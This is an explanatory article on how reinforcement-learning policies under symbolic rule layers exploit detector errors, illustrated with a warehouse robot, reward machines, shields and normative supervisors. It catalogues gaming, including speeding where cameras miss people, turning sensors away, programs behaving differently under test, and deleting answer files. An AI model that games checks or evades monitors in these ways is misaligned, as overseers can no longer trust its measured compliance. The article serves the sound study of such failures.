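# Learned policies that exploit the detectors behind symbolic rules

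## How a symbolic rule reaches a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever led to more reward. The result is a policy, a function from situations to actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the learning target as the expected return, where the return is the sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps t. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

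Engineers often want such an agent to obey explicit rules too, such as speed limits or no-go areas. They could build the rules into the reward by hand, but Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, point out that this gives limited guarantees, handles exceptions and conflicts between rules poorly, and requires retraining whenever a rule changes. In one family of methods, engineers therefore write the rules in a formal language and keep them in a separate component, the rule layer, which applies logic to statements that are either true or false. A trained model has to convert camera images into statements such as "a person is nearby" or "nobody is nearby" before any rule can apply, and that model is sometimes wrong. A policy that trains under the rule layer can come to exploit these errors, and may learn to prevent the model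 from detecting whatever would trigger a rule instead of learning to follow the rule.

### A warehouse robot and its two rules

For example, a robot might carry boxes through a warehouse under two rules. It must not drive fast while a person is nearby, and it must not enter the marked zone. A camera detects whether a person is nearby and whether the robot is in the zone. The robot measures its speed from its own wheels, and this reading can be treated as exact. The rules need three predicates, which are statements about the current situation that are true or false: *person* ("a person is nearby"), *fast* ("the robot is driving fast"), and *zone* ("the robot is inside the marked zone").

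The labelling function determines which predicates are actually true. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, write it as L: S × A × S → 2^AP, where AP is the set of all predicates and 2^AP is the set of all its subsets. The function takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns the predicates that hold for that transition, for example {person, fast}.

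A simulator can compute the labelling function L directly, because the program stores where every person stands. On a real warehouse floor L is unavailable, so the robot uses a detector, a trained model that estimates L from sensor data. The agent that Li and colleagues describe likewise has no access to L, only to what they call an abstraction model, whose output may be wrong. Their motivating example is a car at an intersection, which has to judge from noisy or obstructed cameras and laser scanners whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is.

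The warehouse speed rule needs the camera only to detect its condition, *person*, and the robot measures the forbidden act (driving fast) well enough without the camera. In the zone rule, the camera has to recognise the forbidden act itself.

### A reward machine that charges a penalty

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads predicates and pays out rewards or penalties. Its states serve as memory, so that a reward can depend on what happened earlier and not just on the current step. In the notation of Li and colleagues it is a tuple ⟨U, u₁, F, AP, δ_u, δ_r⟩:

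- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₁ is the one where every run starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U.
- AP is the list of predicates.
- δ_u: U × 2^AP → U ∪ F gives the next machine state.
- δ_r: U × 2^AP → ℝ gives the reward.

A machine for the warehouse needs only two ordinary states, *out* (outside the zone) and *in* (inside the zone), and one terminal state, *end*. It starts in *out*. If a fourth predicate, *delivered*, is true, the machine moves to *end*. Otherwise, it moves to *in* if *zone* is true and to *out* if *zone* is false. It gives a penalty c whenever *person* and *fast* are both true, and another c whenever it is in *out* and *zone* is true. The zone rule forbids entering, so the machine needs a state that records whether the robot was already inside. Without that state, it would penalize the robot again for every step spent inside.

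Here is one short run, first with the true labels and then with labels from a detector that misses the person at step 2 and the zone at step 4.

| Step | True labels | Machine's move and reward | Detector's labels | Machine's move and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {fast} | out → out, 0 | {fast} | out → out, 0 |
| 2 | {fast, person} | out → out, −c | {fast} | out → out, 0 |
| 3 | {zone} | out → in, −c | {zone} | out → in, −c |
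| 4 | {zone} | in → in, 0 | { } | in → out, 0 |
| 5 | {zone} | in → in, 0 | {zone} | out → in, −c |
| 6 | {delivered} | in → end, 0 | {delivered} | in → end, 0 |

Both runs receive a total penalty of 2c by coincidence, so an engineer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the detector works. With the detector in place, the robot is not penalized for speeding past a person and is penalized twice for a single entry into the zone, because the miss at step 4 reset the machine's memory.

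(Definitions vary a little. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, attach rewards to pairs of machine states. In that form the warehouse machine would need an extra state, since a speeding step and an innocent step both lead from *out* back to *out*.)

Whether a missed detection benefits the policy depends on whether the reward is computed from the detector's output. Li and colleagues compute the training rewards from the true labelling function, and the policy uses the detector only to estimate the state of the reward machine. A miss then gives the policy a wrong estimate but does not remove the penalty. If engineers compute the penalty from the detector's output, as they must when they train on a real floor without ground truth, a miss at the right moment removes the penalty. Much of the literature does not address this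 question. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning reward machines from data assume a perfect labelling function, although real detection by sensors or AI models is rarely close to perfect.

### A shield that blocks an action

A shield constrains an agent's actions without changing the penalty scheme. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of how the environment can evolve. They write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

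The coarse model lets the shield plan ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank holds 100 litres and has a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, and possibly none flows out, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. A warehouse shield would similarly have to account for braking distance and block high speed while a person is still some way off. The camera would therefore have to detect people at a greater distance than the bare rule requires.

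An observer function f: S → L maps each state to a label in the set L, and the shield uses only that label to decide which actions are safe. In the warehouse, the detector has to serve as f. If it misses a person, the state is labeled as if nobody were nearby, and the shield still allows fast driving. The shield's formal guarantee holds only for the labels it receives.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must also decide what reward to assign to that action. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the designer can either punish the unsafe action or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. They note that under the second option, unsafe actions may well become part of the optimal policy, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing them. A robot trained this way might regularly select high speed next to people, and only the detector's output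 would trigger the replacement.

### A normative supervisor that derives duties

Real rule books have exceptions, priorities and duties that depend on other duties, and temporal logic handles these awkwardly. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, adds a supervisor to the control loop of an already trained agent. The supervisor uses a logic built to handle such rules.

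1. A localisation module works out the current state and passes it on with the list of possible actions.
2. A translator turns the state into literals. A literal is a predicate or its negation, and the literals together form the facts.
3. The translator joins the facts to the norms in a defeasible theory ⟨Facts, R_C, R_O, >⟩. R_C holds constitutive rules, of the form "x counts as y". R_O holds regulative rules, which oblige, forbid or permit. The relation > settles which rule wins a conflict. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion can fall when further information comes in.
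4. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
5. The supervisor strikes out the forbidden actions, and the policy picks the best of the rest. If nothing is left, the supervisor scores each action by the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and offers the top scorers as the lesser evil.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in the arcade game Pac-Man, with a rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In their longer series of tests, with 1,000 games per condition, a policy that went after ghosts ate 0.87 blue and 0.87 orange ghosts per game without the supervisor, and 0.023 and 0.02 with it. According to the logs, the vast majority of the remaining cases occurred when ghosts had hemmed Pac-Man in and every possible move broke the rule. These results are good, but the supervisor worked from the exact positions of all the characters.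 Neufeld and colleagues add that in more complex applications, the quality of the reasoning will depend on how accurately the agent can approximate the relevant features of its environment.

In the warehouse example, the supervisor's speed rule is written *person* ⇒_O ¬*fast*, which means that if a person is nearby, it is obligatory not to drive fast. If the camera misses a worker standing by a shelf, the literal *person* is not added to the facts.

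SPINdle classifies every rule as applicable, discarded or defeated. It discards a rule when the facts do not satisfy the rule's condition, so it discards the speed rule and derives no duty to drive slowly.

The prover then searches for another way to show that fast driving is forbidden, finds none, and returns the prohibition as refuted. The supervisor treats an action that is neither obligatory nor forbidden as weakly permitted, with P(fast) defined as ¬O(¬fast). It has no "unknown" verdict, so fast driving stays on the list, as it would in an empty aisle.

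A missed detection also disables contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force only when the agent breaks another obligation. For example, the rule book might also say that a robot that has driven fast near a person must stop and call the shift manager. The standard example in philosophy is Forrester's paradox, in which Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Neufeld and colleagues tested a similar rule, that if Pac-Man eats a ghost he must do so while standing still. In a position where every move broke the main rule, the supervisor recommended only "stop". It could do so only because the facts listed the ghost as scared (the state in which Pac-Man can eat it) and within reach, which a move requires to count as eating and trigger the secondary duty. Rules that look back over a whole run also need a record, so the supervisor adds persistent facts when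 it registers a breach. If the robot's camera misses the worker, the supervisor registers no breach, adds no fact and derives no duty to stop. The breach is also missing from the log that an engineer would read afterwards to improve the rules.

The zone rule fails at a different point. It has no condition, so "do not enter the zone" is always in force. A missed detection removes the constitutive link, the fact that makes "drive forward" count as "enter the zone", so driving forward is permitted even though entering is still forbidden.

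The speed rule can instead forbid fast driving by default, with an exception when the aisle is clear. The logic supports this through defeaters, rules that only block a conclusion. A missing fact then leaves the prohibition in force, which is the safer failure. This helps only if "clear" rests on positive evidence, such as an unobstructed view of the whole aisle. If the software asserts "clear" whenever it detects no person, failing to detect someone still permits fast driving.

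All this follows from the definitions of the logic. None of the Pac-Man experiments gave the supervisor a faulty detector, but Neufeld and colleagues did find a similar failure in a variant where only blue ghosts were off limits. Pac-Man could eat a blue ghost by moving into the cell of a power pellet (which makes ghosts scared) at the same moment as the ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. The supervisor's facts were correct at that point but one step out of date when Pac-Man ate the ghost, which was by then scared.

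The supervisor can also reach the policy through training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, defines a second reward function that equals a fixed negative number p if the prover can derive that the chosen action is forbidden in the current state, and 0 otherwise. After 9,000 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, an ordinary learner ate 0.851 ghosts per test game, learners with the extra penalty ate 0.142, and learners with both the penalty and the supervisor's filter ate 0.001. Neufeld traced the one ghost eaten in those last 1,000 games to the same power-pellet collision. The learner receives the same 0 for an allowed action as for a forbidden one that the prover missed because it lacked a fact. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, likewise describes this design as using the labels of visited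 states to determine whether the agent committed a violation.

Secondary (contrary-to-duty) obligations cause trouble for this scheme even when the facts are complete. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, a duty to do one thing makes every alternative equally forbidden, and Neufeld concedes that the learner then receives the same penalty whether or not it fulfils the secondary duty. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) report case studies in which a different method, which minimises penalties for violations, captures these obligations. A secondary duty still takes effect only after a breach has been registered.

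### Misses, false alarms and undetected violations

For the speed rule, the four possible combinations of truth and detector output look like this when the robot drives fast.

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| A person is nearby | Correct detection; driving fast is a detected violation | Miss; driving fast is an undetected violation |
| Nobody is nearby | False alarm; the rule layer penalises or blocks driving that broke no rule | Correct silence; driving fast breaks no rule |

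A miss occurs when the detector fails to detect a person, and an undetected violation occurs when the robot breaks the rule during a miss. If the robot drives slowly past a worker the detector has missed, it does not violate the rule. The number of undetected violations therefore depends on how often the detector misses people and how the robot drives when it does. The policy influences both because it chooses the robot's speed and route, and the route determines what is in the camera's view.

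Detectors miss things for different reasons, which call for different remedies. If a detector drops one frame in fifty for reasons unrelated to the scene, the misses are random noise, and their rate is the same whichever policy is in control. An outsider can also cause misses by laying a tarpaulin over the floor markings or wearing a jacket whose pattern defeats the person detector. Those misses depend on what that person is trying to achieve, and they would occur even if the policy had stopped learning.

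Exploitation by the policy needs no outsider and no change in the detector. Say the detector does badly in one dim aisle between high shelves. Early in training the robot takes that aisle now and then, drives fast past people and collects no penalty there, while the same driving in the bright aisles costs it. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever paid, and the robot takes the dim aisle more and more. Nothing in this requires the policy to represent the camera, let alone to intend anything. The result is detection avoidance, behaviour that lowers the number of detected violations without lowering the number of real ones to match. (It differs from norm avoidance, in which the agent really makes the rule's condition false, against the purpose of the rule.)

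A miss rate that rises during training while the detector stays unchanged suggests exploitation but does not prove it, since the robot may take the dim aisle because it is shorter. In a simulator, one can check by training a second robot with penalties based on the true labels. If it also prefers the dim aisle, the missing penalty was not the reason for the first robot's choice. Outsiders and policies can also both contribute to misses, as when someone's tarpaulin creates a blind spot and further training steers the robot into it.

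Experiments with Pac-Man give some evidence that a learner responds to gaps in a rule layer, although the gap there was in the rules and not in a detector. Neufeld and colleagues tried a norm base in which eating one forbidden ghost lifted the ban for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with roughly 43 ghosts under the plain ban. They suggest that the extra points after a first violation fed back into learning, so that Pac-Man increasingly got into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. They did not test this explanation separately, but it led them to propose withholding the reward for any outcome that results from a violation. In the warehouse, that remedy would again depend on the detector to register the violation.

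## Ways a policy can keep a rule from applying

The warehouse robot can avoid the speeding penalty by slowing down near people. The robot also avoids the penalty if the rule layer never receives the predicate *person* while the robot is driving fast. A policy can cause this in six ways.

| What the robot changes | Example | Is a person really nearby while it speeds? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world, as the rule intends | It takes an aisle with nobody in it | No | Compliance |
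| The world, against the rule's purpose | It drives workers out of an aisle first | No | Norm avoidance |
| Place and moment | It speeds past people in the dim aisle, where the detector often misses them | Yes | Detection avoidance |
| Direction of the sensor | It turns its camera towards the shelves as it passes people | Yes | Detection avoidance |
| Look of the scene | It stacks its boxes so high that they hide people from the camera | Yes | Detection avoidance |
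| The sensor or the record | It interferes with the camera or with the stored labels | Yes | Detection avoidance |

An engineer who has the true labels for a set of recorded runs can use them to recount the violations. If the robot took empty aisles or drove workers away, the count stays the same, because nobody was nearby when it sped. If the robot relied on the detector missing people, the count rises. Random misses also raise it, so a higher count alone does not prove avoidance. The recount cannot distinguish choosing an empty aisle from driving workers out of one, because *person* is false in both cases.

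### Taking an empty aisle and emptying one

A robot that detours through an empty aisle does so to avoid the speed rule's penalty. Without the rule, it would take the shortest route even if people were there. The detour is unobjectionable because the rule presumably exists to keep fast robots away from people, and the detour does that. Responding to the penalty is therefore not enough to make a policy's behaviour norm avoidance.

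The boundary is harder to draw if the robot sounds its horn at the end of an aisle, the workers step out, and it drives through at full speed. *Person* is false for the whole run and nobody risks a collision. If the rule exists only to prevent collisions, the horn is a sensible warning, like the beeper on a reversing lorry. If the rule also exists so that people can pick goods without making way for machines, the horn defeats that purpose, because the workers lose time whenever the robot passes. The predicates are identical under both readings because nobody wrote the rule's purpose into it.

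The engineer could add a predicate for the horn and a rule that limits its use. That would fix this case, but only after someone had noticed the problem, and the next policy might crowd people with its bumper instead. Alcaraz rejects the reply that designers should just write their norms more cautiously, because designers have missed conceptual flaws such as integer overflow many times in computing.

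### Norm avoidance, defined and tested

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses "norm avoidance" for a learning agent that follows the formal rules of a norm but circumvents its purpose. Alcaraz's thesis adds an example in which this behavior arose without being designed. A simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid had to fetch a passenger under several norms, one of which forbade speeding unless the taxi was late. "Evening, with a passenger on board" counted as late. In one variant, the taxi lost no points while waiting without a passenger, but with a passenger it lost 1 point per step at low speed and half a point per step at high speed.

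After 2,000,000 learning steps, the taxi earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, with no violations, by waiting until evening, when it could drive fast, instead of hurrying to its passenger. An incentive of half a point per step was enough to produce this behavior. Better perception would not have prevented it, because it really was evening and the passenger was on board.

Alcaraz's formal definition depends on four terms:

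- An exception *defeats* a norm when the exception's own condition holds.
- A norm is *deactivated* when its triggering condition does not hold. (The prover in Neufeld's supervisor "discards" a rule in the same situation.)
- *Non-compliance* means doing what a norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies.
- A *violation* is non-compliance with a norm that no exception defeats.

A transition (s, a, s′) is then norm avoidant if an exception defeats a norm n, the transition does not comply with n, and at least one of these conditions fails:

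1. External causes defeated n, and no alternative path that complies with n leads to one of the agent's goals.
2. The defeat of n occurred on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no alternative compliant path leaves n undefeated.

Read literally, this requires an agent to meet both conditions to count as innocent, which contradicts one of Alcaraz's own test cases. An obstacle blocks the road and there is no way round, so an exception allows a car to drive on the pavement. The car meets the first condition but not the second, because its only path to the goal is non-compliant, yet Alcaraz marks its behaviour as correct. The conditions make more sense if meeting either one is enough to excuse the agent.

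The definition also covers only defeated norms, not deactivated ones. If the rule is "do not drive fast while a person is nearby", a warehouse robot that makes the workers leave deactivates the norm, so the definition misses this avoidance. If the rule is instead "do not drive fast, unless the aisle is clear", which fails more safely when a fact is missing, the same robot triggers an exception. It then speeds although it could have driven slowly, so it counts as norm avoidant. But so does a robot that takes an empty aisle in order to drive fast, which is what the rule's author wanted. Alcaraz calls the definition preliminary and doubts that computation can settle which cases are proper exceptions without more expert knowledge.

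### A remedy based on responsibility

People sometimes avoid norms too. Alcaraz mentions people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly to get around restrictions on going out. Someone who wanted a dog anyway does nothing wrong by walking it, so a person's motive matters. For a learning agent, Alcaraz replaces motive with a test of responsibility.

The test uses Q-functions, which estimate how much of some quantity will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one Q-function, for reward. Alcaraz adds others for violations, non-compliance and the defeat of norms. Each such event counts as −1, so a higher value means fewer expected events. The agent is responsible for the defeat of norm n if it takes action a in state s although some available action x satisfies

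Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n),

where Q_D is the Q-function for defeats. In other words, another action would have made the exception less likely. The agent carries this responsibility forward to later steps.

A method called Lex selects actions by a strict order of priorities. It first minimises expected violations, then minimises expected non-compliance with norms that the agent itself has defeated, and finally maximises reward. An extension called Lex-C prefers a fully compliant route to a goal if there is one, even when an outside event caused the exception. Another, Lex-O, also excuses an agent that triggered an exception while properly pursuing another goal, such as a household system that shares energy with its neighbours and may then buy more from the grid.

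Alcaraz tested these methods in six small deterministic environments. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The policy with the highest reward lingers at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds, while all three methods make the tram leave on time. The highest-reward policy behaved correctly in one of the six environments, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six.

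These results show that the methods do what Alcaraz designed them to do on cases he built for the purpose. The comparison with the highest-reward policy makes them look somewhat better than they are, because that policy ignores norms altogether and, in three of its five failures, breaks the norm without using an exception. Alcaraz also concedes that readers may disagree about the correct behaviour in the energy-sharing case, the one where Lex-C and Lex-O differ.

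The environments supplied true labels throughout. If a detector supplied them instead, the remedy might have a useful side effect. Under the rule "do not drive fast, unless the aisle is clear", the software would record a defeat whenever the detector reported a clear aisle, rightly or wrongly. A robot that took the dim aisle when it could have taken the bright one would count as responsible for that defeat, and its fast driving would count against it in Lex, even though nobody knew that the detector had missed a person. The drawback is that Lex would treat the robot the same way if the aisle really were empty. This follows from the definitions, but Alcaraz did not test it.

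### Choosing places and moments where the detector is weak

A policy can choose where and when to speed without changing the people, camera or scene, as in the dim aisle example. Whether the trip there is worthwhile depends on the penalty, the miss rates and the extra distance, but it can be worthwhile only if the detector's errors are concentrated somewhere the robot can go.

Learned vision systems do seem to fail in this patchy way. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. With the task, camera view and starting position unchanged, an irrelevant object had no effect in one position and caused the robot to fail in another. The harmful positions formed a connected region, which an average success rate can conceal. The result is only an analogy, because the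 policy failed and not a separate detector. But if a person detector has similar blind regions, a good average on a test set is weak evidence that it works in the one aisle the robot has learned to use.

Research on specification gaming also provides some evidence that optimisation finds such regions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases, includes planners that rely on a learned model of their environment. These tend to choose plans that run through the worst-modelled parts of it, a problem the list traces to Mishra and colleagues (2017). The planner's model predicts what will happen next and does not detect anything, but the dim aisle would attract a policy for the same reason.

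Timing can matter as much as place. In a simulation by Cheney and colleagues (2013), which the list also describes, evolved creatures pushed into the floor between two time steps, when the software did not detect the collision, and gained free energy from the force that threw them back out. Another entry, credited to Wilke and colleagues (2001), concerns self-copying programs. To limit how fast they multiplied, a researcher tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly under test conditions and quickly elsewhere. He then randomised the test inputs, and the programs evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed. The tests measured copying speed correctly, but at moments that differed from the rest of the programs' existence, as a weekly safety audit does in a warehouse.

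*Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a robot captures a swinging pipe with clamps. The first learned correction to the robot's movements lowered contact speed by 18%, but the policy also learned to close the clamps early, which made them land with 22% more force. Training episodes had ended at capture. The researchers fixed this by smoothing the robot's actions, continuing each episode until the pipe was centred, and penalizing the policy for the highest force in the episode. The policy exploited the reward and did not evade any perceptual check. A trained policy from 2025 or 2026 that demonstrably evaded a camera-based safety check would be much stronger evidence.

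### Turning the sensor away

If the warehouse robot's camera is fixed to its body, the camera turns whenever the robot does. A robot that angles its body so the camera faces the shelves can speed past people without detecting them.

*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes a tweet by Custard Smingleigh, who connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. This is an anecdote. The list gives the tweet as the original source and also credits a Tumblr blog, but cites no paper or experiment for it. The quoted text also gives no count of real collisions, so a reader cannot tell whether the vacuum hit as many things as before. Still, it illustrates the mechanism neatly: the bumper was the detector for *collision*, and the vacuum drove with its unmonitored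 side in front. (A simulated agent trained with a reward machine came to reverse through red lights.)

Researchers often train policies to point sensors, usually so that they see more. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) surveys this work, in which reinforcement learning controls what a robot or a network of cameras looks at. The reward can combine better perception, success at the task and a penalty for moving. The survey warns that a policy may exploit the reward structure of its training environment. The warehouse robot gets no reward for seeing people, and one of its penalties applies only when the camera sees them, so its reward encourages it to point the camera away from them. The robot may need the same camera to steer, which limits how far it can do this. A separate camera used only for the rule would remove that limit, unless the robot could not move it.

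### Changing how the scene looks

Something can also block the camera's view of a person, even when the camera points at them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object, with rewards from a model trained on human judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object. The case comes from an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), so it is stronger evidence than the vacuum story. But the policy deceived a person looking at an image, not an automatic detector.

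Another entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* does involve a learned detector. Singh (2019) trained an image classifier to recognise when a robot had pushed a green object onto a red marker, and used the classifier's output as the reward. The robot learned an odd arm movement that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 when the task was not done. The classifier's training data included no failures of that kind. The list also reports agents in Atari games that exploited learned reward models, for example by firing shots that appeared to hit a spider but barely missed.

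In all these cases, the policy benefited from false alarms, in which the judge or model reported a success that had not occurred. The warehouse robot benefits when its detector misses something. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), robots receive a reward of 1 when an automatic detector, using the robot's own cameras, reports success. In one task, the gripper has to be closed and the object has to stay in the detector's view several times in a row. A robot that looked away would lose its reward, whereas the warehouse robot avoids a penalty by looking away. Misses are probably also easier to produce, since darkness, blur, distance or a stack of boxes can cause them, while a false success has to resemble a real one closely enough for the detector to accept it. These experiments don't test that comparison.

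The best-known example of a policy that earns reward by not seeing is a thought experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot could close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. Covering the mess changes how the scene looks, while closing the eyes falls somewhere between turning a sensor away and disabling it. The example shows that such a reward permits this behaviour, but it gives no evidence about how often training would produce it.

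### Interfering with the sensor or the record

A policy might also alter the sensor, the software that processes its output, or the stored labels from which the reward is computed. Krakovna and colleagues call such manipulation reward tampering and point out that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. This assumption holds for an agent confined to a sealed simulator but can fail in the real world, where every specification exists physically, as a function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head.

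*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simple, real case of tampering. Weimer (2013) reported on a program that repaired other software by trial and error. The evaluation compared the repaired software's output with a file of correct answers. The program found a solution that deleted the answer file and output nothing. It could do this only because it had write access to that file. A warehouse robot that can neither reach its camera nor write to its logs has far fewer ways to tamper, though it can still use the dim aisle.

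### The same behaviour without any intent

Descriptions of these cases often use verbs such as "fool" and "pretend", which describe the effect on the observer but explain little about the cause. The self-copying programs had no plan to deceive the researcher. Mutants that copied themselves quickly during the test disappeared, while those that did so only outside it survived. Over many generations, this selection produced behavior that looks cunning. Similarly, reinforcement learning needs only a difference in reward between two ways of acting to produce such behavior.

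Chance can also make a policy look as if it has learned to keep a rule from applying. In *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed*, one controller never missed the narrow tubing when it worked from a noisy simulated camera. With a trained vision network that was ten times more accurate, it missed in 8 of 25 jobs. The noise had happened to jolt the gripper into contact with the pipe. Someone who saw only the first runs would have credited the controller with a skill it did not have. In the warehouse, a few fast trips past undetected workers may also be accidental.

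A robot can also avoid detection because of an unrelated sensor error. In the blog post *my robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of sunshine* (2021), the owner describes a robot vacuum that stopped in a patch of sunlight and would not move until he nudged it into the shade. It also followed the edges of shadows as if they were walls. He says it had no neural network and only very simple programming. A warehouse robot with the same fault would avoid the sunlit aisle and drive through the dim one, where its camera misses people. Its log would resemble that of a robot whose policy had learned to exploit the camera, but removing the speeding penalty would not change its route.

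## Why optimisation favours states where the detector misses

A robot that has learned to exploit its camera takes the dim aisle because of the speeding penalty, and a little algebra shows why. Write R(π) for the return that a policy π can expect from its deliveries, V(π) for the number of real violations it can expect to commit, and L for the penalty per violation (the reward machine's c, and not the labelling function). Leaving discounting aside, the engineers want the policy that maximises

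J_intended(π) = R(π) − L · V(π).

Without true labels, the software can charge only for the violations that the detector reports. If D(π) is the expected number of those, training maximises

J_optimised(π) = R(π) − L · D(π).

Suppose first that the detector never gives a false alarm. Then D(π) = V(π) − U(π), where U(π) is the expected number of undetected violations, and substituting this gives

J_optimised(π) = J_intended(π) + L · U(π).

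Training therefore gives the policy a bonus of L for every undetected violation, although nobody wrote such a bonus into the reward. The bonus would not change which policy scores best if U were the same for all policies, but U depends on where and when the robot speeds. If two policies have equal deliveries and equal real violations, training favours the one with more undetected violations.

Each false alarm has the opposite effect and subtracts L. A detector whose only errors are false alarms is safe to train against, because D(π) is never smaller than V(π), so a policy that keeps detected violations under a limit also keeps real ones under it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) proves a result of this kind. Its evaluator labels whole stretches of behaviour and marks a stretch unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Safe states can therefore be labelled unsafe, but unsafe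 states are never labelled safe, so the learned cost is an upper bound on the true cost. That bound can fail if the evaluator misses even one kind of unsafe state.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) already distinguishes the two objectives. It writes ṙ for the true reward and r̂ for the observed one, with a corruption function that maps ṙ to r̂ in each state. In its boat-racing example, the two rewards agree on most trajectories, but the agent finds a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. A detector miss fits the same scheme, with a true reward of −L and an observed reward of 0.

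### When breaking the rule pays

Let g be the extra return from breaking the rule, compared with the best alternative that keeps it, and let m be the probability that the detector misses the violation. The expected penalty is (1 − m)L. Breaking the rule pays whenever g is larger than that, so the penalty deters only if

L > g / (1 − m).

For a gain of 2, the penalty has to exceed these values:

| Miss probability m | Penalty needed to deter |
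|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 2.04 |
| 0.40 | 3.33 |
| 0.90 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 200 |
| 1 | No penalty is enough |

The required penalty hardly moves while the detector is good and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

If engineers set L very high, false alarms greatly reduce the robot's reward. Suppose the detector reports a person on one trip in ten through an empty aisle. A penalty of 20 then takes away an average of 2 per trip for driving fast where nobody is, which cancels the whole gain, and the robot starts to avoid empty aisles as well. A high penalty can also ruin performance on a task without any false alarms. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft while losing few units. When they set the penalty for losing units to five times the level at which losses and reward weighed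 equally, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

Many methods adjust the penalty weight automatically during training. Shmueli and Shperberg's method raises it after each real episode whose measured cost exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise. The policy, however, learns from costs predicted by a trained model, so a blind spot in that model can therefore make the weight keep rising. If the model predicts no cost for a harmful event, and that event keeps the measured cost above the limit, the weight rises with every update, but the policy is still not penalised for the event because the weight multiplies a prediction that omits it. If engineers instead tied the weight to the detector's count, the weight would fall when the robot moved its speeding into the dim aisle, because the count would fall.

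### Two aisles and a detour

In this example with made-up numbers, the warehouse robot can take a detour that breaks no rule, for a return of 8, or drive fast past a person, for a return of 10. Each detected violation reduces the return by 3. The robot can drive fast in either a lit aisle, where the detector misses 2% of people, or a dim one, where it misses 40%.

| Route | Return | Value with a perfect detector | Value with the real detector |
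|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast through the lit aisle | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 0.98 × 3 = 7.06 |
| Fast through the dim aisle | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 0.60 × 3 = 8.2 |

With a perfect detector, the robot takes the detour. With the real one, the dim aisle yields 0.2 more reward than the detour, so a policy that maximises its reward breaks the rule on every trip. That policy earns 7 per trip under the intended objective, and the bonus for undetected violations adds L · U = 3 × 0.40 = 1.2.

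The penalty itself creates the preference for the dim aisle. With L = 0, both aisles are worth 10 and the robot has no reason to prefer either. With L = 1, the dim aisle is worth 9.4, the lit one 9.02 and the detour 8. The dim aisle is the best route at any penalty between 0 and 3.33, and the robot switches to the detour above that. A penalty below 3.33 therefore prevents no violations and only moves them to the aisle where the detector is worst.

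The detector would log 0.79 violations per trip for a robot that split its trips evenly between the aisles, and 0.60 for one that always took the dim aisle. This drop of about a quarter would look like progress, but both robots would actually commit one violation per trip.

### Test-set and on-policy miss rates

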